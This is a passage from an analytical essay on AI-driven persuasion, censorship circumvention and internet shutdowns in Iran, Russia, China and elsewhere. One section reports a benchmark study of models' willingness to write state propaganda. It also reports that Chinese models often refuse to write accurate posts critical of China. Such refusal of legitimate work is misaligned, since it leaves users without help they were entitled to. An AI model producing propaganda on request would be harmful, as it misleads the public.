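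In most of these studies, the effect faded over weeks or months. About 40% of it remained after a month in the 2025 British study, and about a third of the shift in the election experiments remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost. In the 2026 study with the debaters, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no fading after two weeks, but that is a short time, and the experiment had only about 50 participants. A foreign state trying to keep a population discontented would probably have to return to the same people several times a year.

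Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people in all, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

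That last result makes VPN users a more valuable audience than they first appear. Most of them already dislike the regime, so a foreign state doesn't need to convert them, and AI seems able to move sympathisers to act. But signing one of these petitions, which required a name and an email address, was much less dangerous than going to Evin Prison on 23 June and facing armed men.

### From paid volunteers to a censored public

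Every participant in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers paid most of them. The median conversation in the 2026 debater study lasted 14 minutes, and few people outside a survey would spend that long arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025) and that nothing would happen to them if it succeeded. Someone in Tehran who gets a political message from an unknown account has to consider that the police may have sent it.

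Even measuring the effect of propaganda is harder under a dictatorship. People who fear the authorities may tell a researcher that they support the government even if they don't. A survey could therefore show no change after a campaign that had changed many minds, or show a shift in support when only people's level of fear had changed.

A regime can also warn its people about the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning cut the change in their beliefs by 28%, mainly because they argued back more. An Iranian who hears that a message comes from Israel may discount it far more heavily, especially while Israel is bombing Iran. If he has stopped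 believing his own government, he may not discount it at all.

Iran's regime gives such warnings constantly. When Iranians protested over the economy in December 2025 and January 2026, state-backed accounts blamed the protests on the CIA and the Mossad, according to Iran International's *How Tehran whitewashes its crimes abroad*. The claim is more believable when foreign campaigns are easy to find. Al Jazeera's *Network linked to Israel pushes to shape external Iran protest narrative* described Israeli officials and suspicious accounts pushing the hashtag #FreeThePersianPeople during those protests.

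Censorship, though an obstacle, may also make foreign persuasion more effective, because people may be hearing its arguments for the first time. The British participants had already heard most of the arguments about taxes and immigration. In Beijing, the students who started reading foreign news changed a great deal. They trusted their government less, grew more pessimistic about China's economy and said they were more willing to act politically. But they passed little of what they learned on to their roommates, so Chen and Yang calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many more people got uncensored access.

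Foreign media can also make people more content. For decades, most East Germans could watch West German television, but the signal didn't reach the area around Dresden. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), the political scientists Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller used surveys of young East Germans from 1988 and 1989 to compare those who had Western television with those who didn't. Those who had it were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that people watched mostly for entertainment, which made a dull life easier to bear. The respondents might have lied, but places without Western television also had more applications to leave the country.

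This result is evidence against the simple idea that outside information weakens a regime. However, the channel was full of films and game shows, while an AI campaign can be entirely political. People chose to watch the films and game shows, and they may not choose purely political content.

### Getting people to act together

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how two almost identical crowds can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. Suppose 100 people have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, the person with threshold 2 joins those two, and so on until all 100 are protesting.

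If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first protester still goes out, but nobody is willing to be second, so everyone else stays at home. A newspaper might report that the first town rose up and the second was loyal apart from one eccentric, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

Propaganda can be added to the second town. Suppose that a very successful campaign reaches the 50 most reluctant people and lowers each of their thresholds by 12, while a second campaign lowers a single person's threshold from 2 to 1:

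| Town | Average threshold | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.50 | 100 |
| One person changed from 1 to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| After the campaign that reaches 50 people | 43.51 | 1 |
| After the campaign that reaches one person | 49.50 | 100 |

In this example, the campaign that changed one person's mind started a revolt, while the one that changed 50 people's minds achieved nothing. Persuasion experiments report average effects, which are almost useless here for predicting what the town will do. A foreign state would need to know who might become the second protester, which even that person probably doesn't know.

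The economist Timur Kuran explained why outsiders find this so hard to see in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* (1989) and his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People under a dictatorship hide what they want, which he calls preference falsification, so everyone can hate the government while believing that their neighbours support it. Each person weighs the discomfort of pretending against the danger of speaking out, and the danger shrinks as more people join in. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised even the dissidents who led them.

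Private persuasion may therefore not lead to protests. If a chatbot convinces 10,000 people in separate conversations, each of them knows only that their own mind has changed. Conversation is better than a broadcast at changing minds, but people who see a broadcast know that others have seen it too. Recipients of the BadeSaba notifications could similarly guess that millions of people had received the same message, though not how many agreed with it.

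PRISONBREAK used its balcony videos to fake the missing knowledge, which can work in principle. In the second town, a video that convinces everyone that two people are already protesting would bring out both people with threshold 2. With the original protester, they make three, so the person with threshold 3 joins, and there really is a protest. But if the most willing person after the first needed 20 others, the video would have to fake a crowd of 20, and whoever came out would find the street almost empty and go home. People can also easily check whether a large crowd is real. A family in Tehran could open a window at eight o'clock and hear whether the neighbours were shouting.

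The most famous case of foreign media bringing out a crowd involved a channel that people trusted. On the evening of 9 November 1989, after a confused press conference by an East German official, West German television reported that East Germany was opening its border. The guards in Berlin had no orders to open it, but thousands of people went to the crossings to see for themselves, and by midnight the guards had let them through. Millions had watched the same news at the same time, from a broadcaster that had spent decades earning their trust. A fake account created in 2023 can't match that. Even so, West German television seems to have done little to spread the protests of the preceding weeks. *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kern, 2011) found that the protests spread no faster or further in places that could receive it.

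A regime can use thresholds too. If the police in the original town arrest the one person with threshold 0, the other 99 stay at home, and none of them learns how close they came to protesting. Surveillance is good at finding people like him because they have protested before. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, thinks that surveillance AI that Iran installed during and after the 2022 protests probably helped the regime to crush those of January 2026 violently. Violence also raises the thresholds of those who remain. When BadeSaba's users read in February that help had arrived, they had just seen the regime's violence against the people who had gone out first, in January.

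### The same problem from the other side

Authoritarian states also run AI campaigns against democracies, and face similar hurdles. Reaching people is easy, since democracies don't filter most foreign content. The Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) in *InfoOps Bench*. They also report that Iranian state actors flooded social media with AI-generated pictures and videos exaggerating Iran's military strength during the conflict of 2025 and 2026.

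Getting people to act is also easier in a democracy. Voters don't need to know what their neighbours will do, because each votes alone and in secret, and nobody arrests the first to change sides. A two-point shift in opinion that would be too small to start protests in a dictatorship can decide a close election. But the result is a change of government, which the system is built to survive. A foreign state can help one party win this way, but would find it much harder to stop the police and the courts from working.

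Quelle and colleagues also tested whether AI companies' models would help spread propaganda. They asked 17 models to write social media posts supporting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked outlets. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided spreading the claim in 91% of its responses, but a small model from the French company Mistral did so in only 9%. A state that wants text for a campaign will choose a model that complies.

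A regime spreading propaganda at home has the easiest task of any propagandist. It already has the audience and can repeat its messages every day, so it matters little if the effect of each one fades within months. People don't even have to believe the messages, as long as they think their neighbours do. *Iran's Information Warfare During the December 2025 – January 2026 Protests*, from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, reports that Iran's official channels first admitted that some grievances were real, then blamed foreigners, and then declared victory and national unity. In Granovetter's terms, a show of unity signals to people waiting for others to join the protests that nobody will.

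AI models may strengthen this advantage without anyone planning a campaign. Quelle and colleagues cite research showing that models rate governments more favourably when people ask in the language of a country with tight media control, because the models learned from that country's state media. They also asked models to write posts about accurate claims critical of China. All the Chinese models except GLM-5.2 complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than they did with harmless political claims. A Chinese citizen who asks one of these models for help with an accurate but critical post may therefore be refused.

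## Do outside AI tools and satellite internet help dissidents more than they endanger them?

A dissident whose own country's chatbots refuse to help with a critical post might turn to a foreign one. Amodei goes much further in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He would like everyone to carry a "superhumanly effective AI version of Popović" in their pocket, one that dictators can't block or censor. Srđa Popović was a leader of Otpor, the Serbian youth movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000, and has since written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people. Amodei thinks democracies with the best AI might be able to offer such services through channels that autocracies lack the skill to shut or monitor. He is much less confident about this than about his medical forecasts, and admits that his political ideas may be "unrealistically utopian".

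To benefit from an AI adviser, dissidents would need a connection that the regime can't cut and a device that the police haven't tampered with. They would also have to hide what they are doing, and enough of them would have to be willing to act on what they learn. In *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay* (2025), the commentator Richard D. North doubts that they would even receive the advice. He argues that controlling information begins with controlling the airwaves and the handsets, and that authoritarians seem quite good at that.

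### Getting past the filter

The most common tool for getting around internet censorship is the virtual private network, or VPN. It encrypts everything a phone sends and passes it to a server abroad, which fetches the blocked page. The phone company can see that the customer is exchanging scrambled data with that server, but not which page the customer is reading. Censors respond by finding the servers and blocking them.

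*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes several ways to get around internet censorship. Tor sends traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, which makes it hard for anyone to link a user to the websites they visit. Its Snowflake system lets volunteers abroad turn their web browsers into temporary entry points, which are so numerous and short-lived that censors struggle to list them. Psiphon runs its own servers and switches between methods of connecting.

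Encryption hides a message's contents but not its size or timing. Machine learning models trained on examples of these patterns can tell a VPN from a video call. EA Crux Project's *Authoritarian Tools* lists this technique among the methods that China's Great Firewall uses to block VPNs. The makers of a circumvention tool can use the same technique to adjust their traffic until a detector mistakes it for a video call. AI agents could also write and test new disguises quickly, though the censor's agents could learn to detect them just as quickly. There is little evidence so far on which side gains more.

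A censor that blocks VPNs risks blocking ordinary traffic by mistake. If a national filter checks 100 million ordinary connections a day and wrongly flags one in 200 as a VPN, it will break 500,000 connections a day, including some to banks and ministries. A government may normally prefer to let some VPNs through, but it may not care about the disruption during an uprising. When Iran partly restored the internet in late January 2026, it blocked nearly everything foreign that wasn't on a list of approved services. Under that kind of filtering, a tool has to pass for an approved service, not just look harmless. Better AI therefore helps with disguise mainly while the regime still wants most of the internet to work.

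Some 30 million Iranians used American-funded VPNs during the protests of 2022, according to State Department data cited in *U.S. Smuggled Thousands of Starlink Terminals Into Iran After Protest Crackdown*, a Wall Street Journal report that ran in To Vima. In June 2025, when Iran's government cut international traffic by about 90%, these services still gave around a fifth of Iranians limited access. Wide use also protects users, because the police can't treat everyone who has a VPN as a dissident if most of the country uses one to watch Instagram.

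The main danger is an untrustworthy VPN, because whoever runs the server can see which sites a customer visits. Iranians on X accuse the filtering authorities and the IRGC of profiting from VPN sales. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, points out that buying a VPN with a bank card identifies the buyer. Tools made in good faith can also put users at risk. The developers of Haystack, a privacy program for Iranian dissidents, released it too early, and its malfunction exposed a number of activists. A lead in AI could help, since developers can use the newest model to look for such flaws before the police do. For most people, a well-tested VPN is probably worth the risk, but it won't work once the government has cut the internet connection.

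### Starlink in Iran

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, avoids that problem. A dish about the size of a pizza box exchanges data with satellites overhead, which relay it through a ground station in another country, so none of it goes through the gateways that Iran's government controls. This advantage comes from rockets and roughly 11,000 satellites, and depends little on a lead in AI.

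On 8 January 2026, during the protests, Iran's government cut the country off from the global internet and for a time shut down domestic networks and landlines too. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) dates this shutdown, the first of the year, to 8–25 January. Starlink, which SpaceX provided free, was then practically the only way to get pictures of the killings out of the country. Aceto and colleagues put the number of smuggled terminals at about 50,000, or one for every 1,800 Iranians.

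Smugglers and activists brought in many of these terminals, and foreign governments paid for some of them. After the crackdown, the United States secretly sent in roughly 6,000, its first direct delivery. The State Department had bought nearly 7,000, partly with money taken from other internet-freedom programmes. Naftali Bennett, a former Israeli prime minister, said in June that Israel had also smuggled in terminals to help protesters coordinate and ultimately topple the government, according to The Express Tribune's *Israel smuggled Starlink systems into Iran, former PM says* (2026). The head of the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the American government, told Congress that the foundation had also invested in Starlinks for Iran, according to testimony quoted in a hostile account, Consortium News' *NED Leader Boasts of Starlink Role in Iran Protests* (2026).

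The service worked badly during the January protests. Aceto and colleagues report that Iran's jamming raised packet loss to as much as 80%. At that rate, a terminal has to send each packet of data five times on average to get it through, so a text message may arrive while a video call fails. Jammers cover limited areas, so they are more useful around a protest than across a country.

Iranian officials have since disagreed in public about how well they can fight Starlink. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the state body that oversees the internet, said on television in October that Iran had first disabled terminals in January. According to an AFP report, Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026), he didn't say how. A few days earlier, on 30 September, a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, had warned that if Starlink became widespread, the government would have to cut off the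 electricity in the next crisis to keep people offline.

Both men may be partly right, since a government that can jam a few thousand dishes in central Tehran might be unable to jam several million across Iran. Both also had reasons to exaggerate. Digital Impact Lab reads Hakami's remark as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals. A power blackout would stop hospitals, water pumps and the state's own offices, while terminals with batteries or generators might stay online.

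The regime has also tried diplomacy. It summoned Norway's ambassador over Starlink on 4 October, according to *Iran's War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), an article from an exiled opposition group. Norway is one of the countries that registered Starlink's satellites with the United Nations' telecommunications agency, so Iran can complain to Norway about the service, which has no licence in Iran.

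A Starlink terminal is much more dangerous to own than a VPN. Possession can bring several years in prison, and the authorities search suspects' homes and roofs. The dish needs a clear view of the sky, gives off radio signals and is hard to explain away. American experts on internet freedom warned that using Starlink without a VPN makes users easier for the authorities to locate. Some newer phones can connect to satellites without a dish, but Radio Farda's *How did Starlink become a "reality" in Iran?* cautions that not every phone can do so in every country.

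VPNs and satellite terminals compete for money. Psiphon, a VPN, had about 18.4 million active users in Iran in January, but during the shutdown it detected only 1,500 people using it over Starlink, fewer than one in 12,000. Its American funding has fallen from $18.5 million in 2024 to $5.9 million, which would come to 32 cents per user even if Psiphon spent it all on Iran. Mora Namdar, then the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, had argued in a memo for buying terminals because a VPN is "useless when the internet is shut down". That is true, but it is a reason to have both, since VPNs serve millions of people on ordinary days and a few thousand dishes can get evidence out during a shutdown.

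People without a satellite dish can get their videos out by taking them on a memory card to someone who has one. So a terminal may benefit a movement overall even if the risk to the person whose roof it is on outweighs what that person gains. Getting evidence out didn't stop the violence. The regime killed thousands of protesters in January and ended the protests, and most of the American terminals arrived only afterwards.

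### When the help comes from a foreign state

Few rulers admit that their own people want them gone, so they blame foreigners. Whether real foreign help makes things worse for a movement is a question that political scientists have studied for some time. Chenoweth and Stephan (2021), in *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns*, collected 25,265 reported cases of outside support. They compared the support with the course of 68 campaigns, nearly all between 2000 and 2013, that tried to remove a government or win independence without violence. These are some of the patterns they found:

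| Kind of support | Reported cases | Campaigns with more of it tended to have |
|---|---|---|
| Training for activists | 109 | More participants, fewer deaths, more defections from the security forces |
| Support for local media | 598 | Fewer deaths, more defections, more success |
| Support from companies | 35 | More participants, fewer deaths, no clear difference in success |
| Support from prominent individuals | 165 | More deaths, often fewer defections |
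| Support for local armed groups | 20 | More deaths, fewer defections, no successes |

Money was by far the most common kind of support, but paying movements directly was associated with lower participation and had no other consistent effect. In Belarus, payments to activists in the youth movement Zubr caused jealousy and divisions. Otpor, by contrast, had only one paid employee, and its foreign donors mostly covered expenses such as rent and equipment.

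These are correlations from a small sample, and donors may choose movements that look likely to win. Chenoweth and Stephan partly address this by looking at training given before a campaign began, when nobody could be sure it would start, but the best result in the table still rests on 109 cases. The data also leave out secret support, such as the delivery of the terminals to Iran. Nearly half the cases of company support come from the campaign against apartheid, so they are a poor guide to the effects of SpaceX's support.

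Foreign governments' support before a campaign was also associated with more defections, but about 70% of that support went to the target's own government, for purposes such as strengthening courts or monitoring elections. A regime that considers the donor its enemy won't accept such a programme, so a leading state would have to help behind the regime's back. Chenoweth and Stephan cite earlier research that links outside help for movements to fewer defections and a higher risk of massacres. A likely reason is that soldiers who might refuse to shoot their neighbours find it easier to shoot people they take for foreign agents.

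Sponsors make this worse by publicizing their help. On 24 September, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu held up a Starlink terminal at the United Nations, according to InternetUA's *Iran says it disabled Starlink terminals during protests* (2026). In *Starlink* (2026), Iran's state-run Press TV used Israel's admission of smuggling to present the satellite network as a threat to national sovereignty. When news of the American deliveries broke in February, Farzaneh Badiei, an internet-policy analyst who grew up in Iran, expected Iranian officials to hold it against users, according to Combs's *US 'sneaked Starlink devices into Iran during internet blackout'* (2026). Governments can use such publicity against recipients, as in Sudan in 2012, when a newspaper allied with the president named groups that received money from the National Endowment for Democracy and the government shut several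 of them down.

Iran's regime was already blaming the CIA and the Mossad, so publicity about outside help matters mostly for its effect on people who hadn't believed the accusation, perhaps including some of the officers who would have to refuse orders for a movement to succeed. Politicians who boast about the help gain credit at home, but people in Iran suffer the consequences.

Encouragement from abroad may endanger dissidents more than equipment does. During the January protests, President Trump told Iranians that help was on its way. Analysts told The Wall Street Journal that more people went into the streets because they expected American airstrikes on the regime. No strikes came until the war began on 28 February, after the regime had crushed the protests. A promise like this can simultaneously make many people more willing to protest, which a persuasive chatbot struggles to do, but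 it leaves them exposed if no help comes.

### An adviser in every pocket

Chenoweth and Stephan's result on training is the best evidence for Amodei's idea, because an AI version of Popović would be a trainer. It could explain how to organise a strike, keep a march peaceful or talk to a nervous policeman, and it could fit its advice to a particular town, which a handbook can't do. It could be useful without being much better than a human trainer, since most dissidents have never met one.

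But the people activists met at training may have mattered more than the lessons. Activists learned there from others who had done the same thing elsewhere, and they made plans together. A private conversation with a model offers none of that. Iranians have also had translated guides to civil resistance for years, some broadcast by radio, so a lack of knowledge may not be what holds them back.

Iran's choices suggest that the regime worries more about people talking to each other than about their using foreign AI. According to Aceto and colleagues, the services it officially allowed in late January included ChatGPT, Gmail and Google Maps, while WhatsApp, which had generally worked before the shutdown, was blocked. Using ChatGPT was hardly private, though. One pilot scheme for international access required users to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and promise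 in writing not to misuse the connection. Encryption may hide questions on their way to the model, but police who seize a phone may still find the answers on it.

An AI service could do more for a movement if it helped people act together. In Granovetter's second town, one person protests and 99 stay at home because nobody is willing to be second. If a service privately asked each resident how many others would have to join them, and named a day only once everyone's condition was met, all 100 would turn out together.

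The same service would hold a list of residents ranked by their willingness to rebel, which the secret police would want. The police could also sabotage the service without breaking into it. If 20 people had each pledged to turn out only if at least 60 others did, the police could add 50 fake pledges and arrest the 20 when they arrived. Cryptography can hide the names, but anonymous pledges are easier to fake. The adviser therefore seems fairly safe for teaching dissidents but much more dangerous for organising them, which is where they need the most help.

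### Who can switch it off

Outside help for dissidents depends on providers who have other interests. When the State Department moved money to Starlink, it let funding lapse for two of the five VPN services it had supported in Iran. Bennett said that Israel's current government had halted the smuggling effort, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Former PM Naftali Bennett reveals alleged Israel effort to boost Iran internet access*. In February, the United States was sending in terminals while negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme, and an agreement might well have ended the deliveries.

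The sponsor's other policies can also block dissidents' access. An official at Iran's communications ministry estimated in May that 30% of foreign websites were closed to Iranian connections because of sanctions. The company that runs a website may refuse to serve someone even after he gets past the regime's filter.

A private company, SpaceX, largely decides who can use Starlink in Iran. Iranian forces themselves used the network during the war to command troops and oversee drone attacks on American forces, according to a Washington Post investigation described in *Iran Used Elon Musk's Starlink to Attack US Forces* (Paoletto, 2026). Musk was reportedly enraged. SpaceX could deactivate the terminals in Iran, but dissidents and ordinary Iranians also depend on them, as *Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone attacks* (Ma, 2026) notes. If the company can't tell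 a drone unit's terminal from a student's, it has to leave both connected or cut off both. The American government might take that decision away from Musk if it were losing soldiers.

AI companies have the same power over models that run on their servers. They can close an account, change what the model will discuss or leave a country, and a government can order them to. A small open-weight model, however, can run on a laptop without an internet connection, so no company can withdraw it and no censor can see the questions. It would be less capable than the newest models and wouldn't know the latest news, and dissidents would still need a connection to send videos out of Iran. But it may be good enough to advise them on how to run a strike, in which case a leading state's advantage in AI matters less to dissidents than Amodei supposes.

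## How can a regime with weaker AI keep a stronger state out?

A regime can download the same open-weight models as its dissidents and use them to patch its own software. Most of its other defences work without AI. It can cut its people off from foreign networks, keep its secrets on paper, choose its AI suppliers carefully or threaten to hit back. All of these have drawbacks, and Iran suffered heavily from cutting off foreign networks in the spring of 2026.

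### Cutting the connection

Nearly all data entering or leaving Iran passes through the gateways of two state bodies, chiefly the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). Phone and internet companies need these gateways for their foreign connections, so the government can cut those connections by giving orders to a small number of companies, as Digital Impact Lab points out. Iran also has a domestic system, the National Information Network, which can keep banks, ministries and Iranian apps running while the gateways are closed.

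Iran has refined its method of blocking internet traffic. Every network announces which internet addresses it can deliver data to, and in 2019 Iran withdrew many of these announcements. The share of its address blocks with a visible route from abroad fell from 85% to 55%. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that in 2026 TIC left the announcements in place and discarded the data on arrival. This makes it easier to let a few chosen addresses through.

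The 88-day shutdown began on 28 February, hours after the first American and Israeli strikes, and was nearly complete by the next day. At the low point, in late March and early April, scanners abroad could find only about 11,000 Iranian machines, roughly 1% of the usual number. State, commercial and mobile networks had gone offline at almost the same time, which suggests that TIC was enforcing the cut centrally.

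The authorities called the shutdown a military necessity, and it probably made some spying harder, because a hacked camera can't send pictures to Tel Aviv through a gateway that TIC has closed. But Israel continued to find and kill senior officials throughout March. The machines that stayed reachable included parts of a major mobile operator's core network, the state's backbone and TIC's own gateway. A foreign spy agency would want access to these more than to most of the machines that became unreachable. In May, the communications minister said that about 500 communications sites had come under attack during the war. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), from an Iranian digital-rights group, interprets this as a reference to cyberattacks and questions what the shutdown had protected. He may also have meant masts and exchanges that bombs had hit.

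Senior officials kept their access through special SIM cards known as white SIMs. Approved customers could buy a service called Internet Pro, which the government officially launched on 14 April, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) reports that eligible customers included members of the Chamber of Commerce, technology companies and vetted merchants. Buyers paid five times the normal price and had to agree to surveillance, according to Vesteinsson's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), written for the American organisation Freedom House.

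Everyone else had to find a VPN that still worked. A gigabyte of access had cost about 10,000 tomans before the war and now cost 400,000 to 700,000, according to *The price of access*. A café owner in Tehran told Euronews (2026) that he was spending 15 million tomans a month, around €75, on one gigabyte a day.

The exemptions made the shutdown bearable for people whose support the regime needed. But they also weakened it as a defence, because ministers were still online and are more valuable targets than students.

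Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct loss from the internet shutdown at $30–40 million a day and thought indirect losses were probably twice that, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). Over 88 days, the direct loss would come to about $3 billion. An official of the national IT guild gave a lower estimate of around $1 billion in damage to the digital economy over the first 50 days. Both men represent businesses that wanted the internet back, so their estimates may be high. But the government's own communications minister said about 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet.

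The shutdown also divided the elite. On 25 May, a committee that the president had set up voted nine to two to restore access. Four opponents went to court, and the court suspended the committee's authority the next day, but the government reopened the gateways anyway. It defended itself by citing a survey in which only 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions as they were. Real support may have been even lower if some respondents hid their opposition.

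The reopening only partly restored Iranians' internet access. Three days later, international traffic was at about 60% of its level before January. WhatsApp still didn't work, even with a VPN, and some customers were still receiving advertisements for Internet Pro. In June, a source in the communications sector told Habibinia that security officials had made tighter control a condition of reopening (*This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, 2026). According to Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026), Filterwatch had argued in January that the regime wanted to go further and limit global internet access to people with security clearance. Internet Pro has given the regime some practice at this kind of restriction.

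A shutdown can also backfire. On 28 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour, then a graduate student at Yale, argued that the shutdown had spread the unrest. CBS News explained that people who had ignored the protests now noticed them, and many left home to check on relatives or find out what was happening. In a passage quoted by Poynter (2011), Hassanpour argued that the shutdown also decentralised the rebellion, because protesters had to find other ways to communicate.

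Some of the growth in the protests that Hassanpour credits to the shutdown would have happened anyway, because 28 January was a Friday and organisers had already called for large protests after prayers. Egypt's army also declined to fire on the crowds, whereas Iran's security forces killed thousands of people in January 2026.

In its January 2026 shutdown, the Iranian regime disrupted even its domestic network, much as Mubarak had shut down nearly everything. In its wartime shutdown the same year, it kept that network running, so people could still use Iranian messaging apps and had less need to go out for news. If Hassanpour is right about why people went into the streets, a working national network makes a shutdown less dangerous for the regime. Iran's wartime calm is weak evidence for this, though, because falling bombs also kept people indoors.

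### Staying apart for good

China can normally block foreign websites without cutting its internet connection. When someone there looks up the address of a blocked site, equipment at the border can send a false answer that arrives before the real one. It can also break connections to forbidden sites, and it contacts suspicious servers abroad to test whether they are VPNs. Most foreign business traffic passes, and Chinese apps replace blocked foreign services, so the system does much less economic damage than a shutdown would. Vesteinsson still ranks China with Iran and Myanmar as the worst countries for internet freedom in 2026.

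The Great Firewall controls what people in China can read online, but it is poor protection against intruders, so the state still has to secure each of its servers separately. In 2022, a hacker offered to sell what he described as Shanghai police records on a billion people. The database had been accessible online without a password for more than a year.

Russia started with a more open internet and has had to close it in stages. A 2019 law requires every internet provider to install filtering boxes that only the state censor, Roskomnadzor, controls. In Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026), an industry source says the boxes can't always handle the traffic, so blocked sites sometimes become accessible. The ministry in charge wants to increase their capacity two and a half times by 2030, at a cost of about $186 million.

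Since September 2025, Russia has also kept a list of approved services meant to keep working when it shuts down mobile internet. The list began with 57 websites and had passed 900 by November 2026, when the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said it was close to its technical limit, according to the newspaper Kommersant. Approved sites often share internet addresses with other customers of the same hosting company, so banned sites and VPNs can get through by using those addresses. In August, the ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites to separate blocks of addresses, the Moscow Times' Russian service reported.

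The shutdowns are unpopular even among the regime's supporters. Central Moscow had no mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March, and Russians have gone back to cash and paper maps. Regional governors and pro-war reporters complained, as did schoolchildren, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026). Officials cite the threat of Ukrainian drones, but Mediazona found that strikes continued in the south despite the shutdowns.

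The state is also pushing people onto a messenger, Max. Managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow have to use it to contact residents, and since July the major mobile carriers have not charged for the data it uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026). Washington can't switch off a domestic messenger, but Max collects the whole country's conversations in one place, where a single intrusion could expose them. Russian army units in Ukraine have orders not to use it because it isn't secure enough. Officials have bought separate phones just to install it, though they seem more afraid of their own security service than of a foreign one.

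North Korea has gone furthest in controlling what its people do online. Ordinary people with a computer or smartphone can use only a domestic network, and only a tiny elite has access to the internet, so the regime has little to disconnect in a crisis. When a lone American hacker repeatedly knocked the country's few public websites offline in early 2022, hardly any North Koreans would have noticed. A smuggled North Korean phone that the BBC examined in 2025 took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it where the user couldn't open it.

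Such isolation forces a foreign state to take much greater risks, like sending people in to plant a device, a job no AI model could do for them. According to The New York Times, the United States sent Navy SEALs to the North Korean coast in 2019 to plant a device that would intercept Kim Jong Un's communications. The SEALs met a small boat, killed the people on board and left without planting the device.

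Iran, unlike North Korea, had an online economy to lose. The monitoring group NetBlocks calls Iran the first country to have had internet access and then reverted to a national network (SBS, 2026). A state can quickly build the means to do this. In July 2025, Kyrgyzstan's president ordered every provider to send its international traffic through one state-owned company, and the monopoly took effect a month later.

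### Paper, informers and police officers

In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how widely American agencies were spying, the Russian service that guards the Kremlin ordered 20 typewriters. A hacker can't reach a typed page, and paper is bulky to steal. The Israeli-trained agents who broke into the Tehran warehouse in 2018 had to carry away half a ton of nuclear files, by Israel's account. Hackers could have copied the same files from a badly protected server overnight without setting foot in Iran.

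Paper records are slow to search and quickly go out of date. A policeman at a checkpoint can check drivers against a list of 50 names, but not 50,000, and a list he received on Monday doesn't include anyone added on Tuesday.

A regime that replaces software with people needs a great many people. The Stasi had one full-time employee for roughly every 180 East Germans. At that ratio Iran, with about 90 million people, would need half a million employees, who would still have to recruit informers. Each of these people knows something worth selling to a foreign agency, and each might refuse an order at a critical moment. Giving up software to protect against hackers therefore makes a regime more dependent on loyalty, the part of control that AI helps with least.

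An adversary can also compromise simple devices. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, gave its members pagers because Israel could track their mobile phones, but it bought the pagers from a supplier it didn't know. Israel had secretly made them and hidden explosives inside. It detonated them in September 2024, killing at least a dozen people and wounding thousands.

Keeping some records online and others offline seems more practical. The watch list has to be online for checkpoints to use it, but the names of informers don't have to be. The regime would also lose more if a foreign state got those names than if it got the watch list.

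### Where the regime gets its AI

Few regimes will give up AI altogether, so they have to decide whose to use. They have four main choices:

| Source | Likely capability | Who could cut it off | Who might have hidden access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building its own | Well behind, for most states | Chip suppliers, gradually | Chip makers, or anyone who tampers with the training data |
| Running an open-weight model | A few months behind | Nobody, once it is downloaded | The developer, through behaviour trained into the model |
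| Buying a service from a second power | Near that power's best | The second power | The second power |
| Renting from the leading state | At or near the frontier | The leading state, within days | The leading state and the company |

Almost no one can afford to build a frontier model. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars, and they expect single training runs to pass a billion dollars by 2027. But a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could be matched for less than ten million in 2026, so a determined state can always build an older level of AI, which may be good enough for sorting posts.

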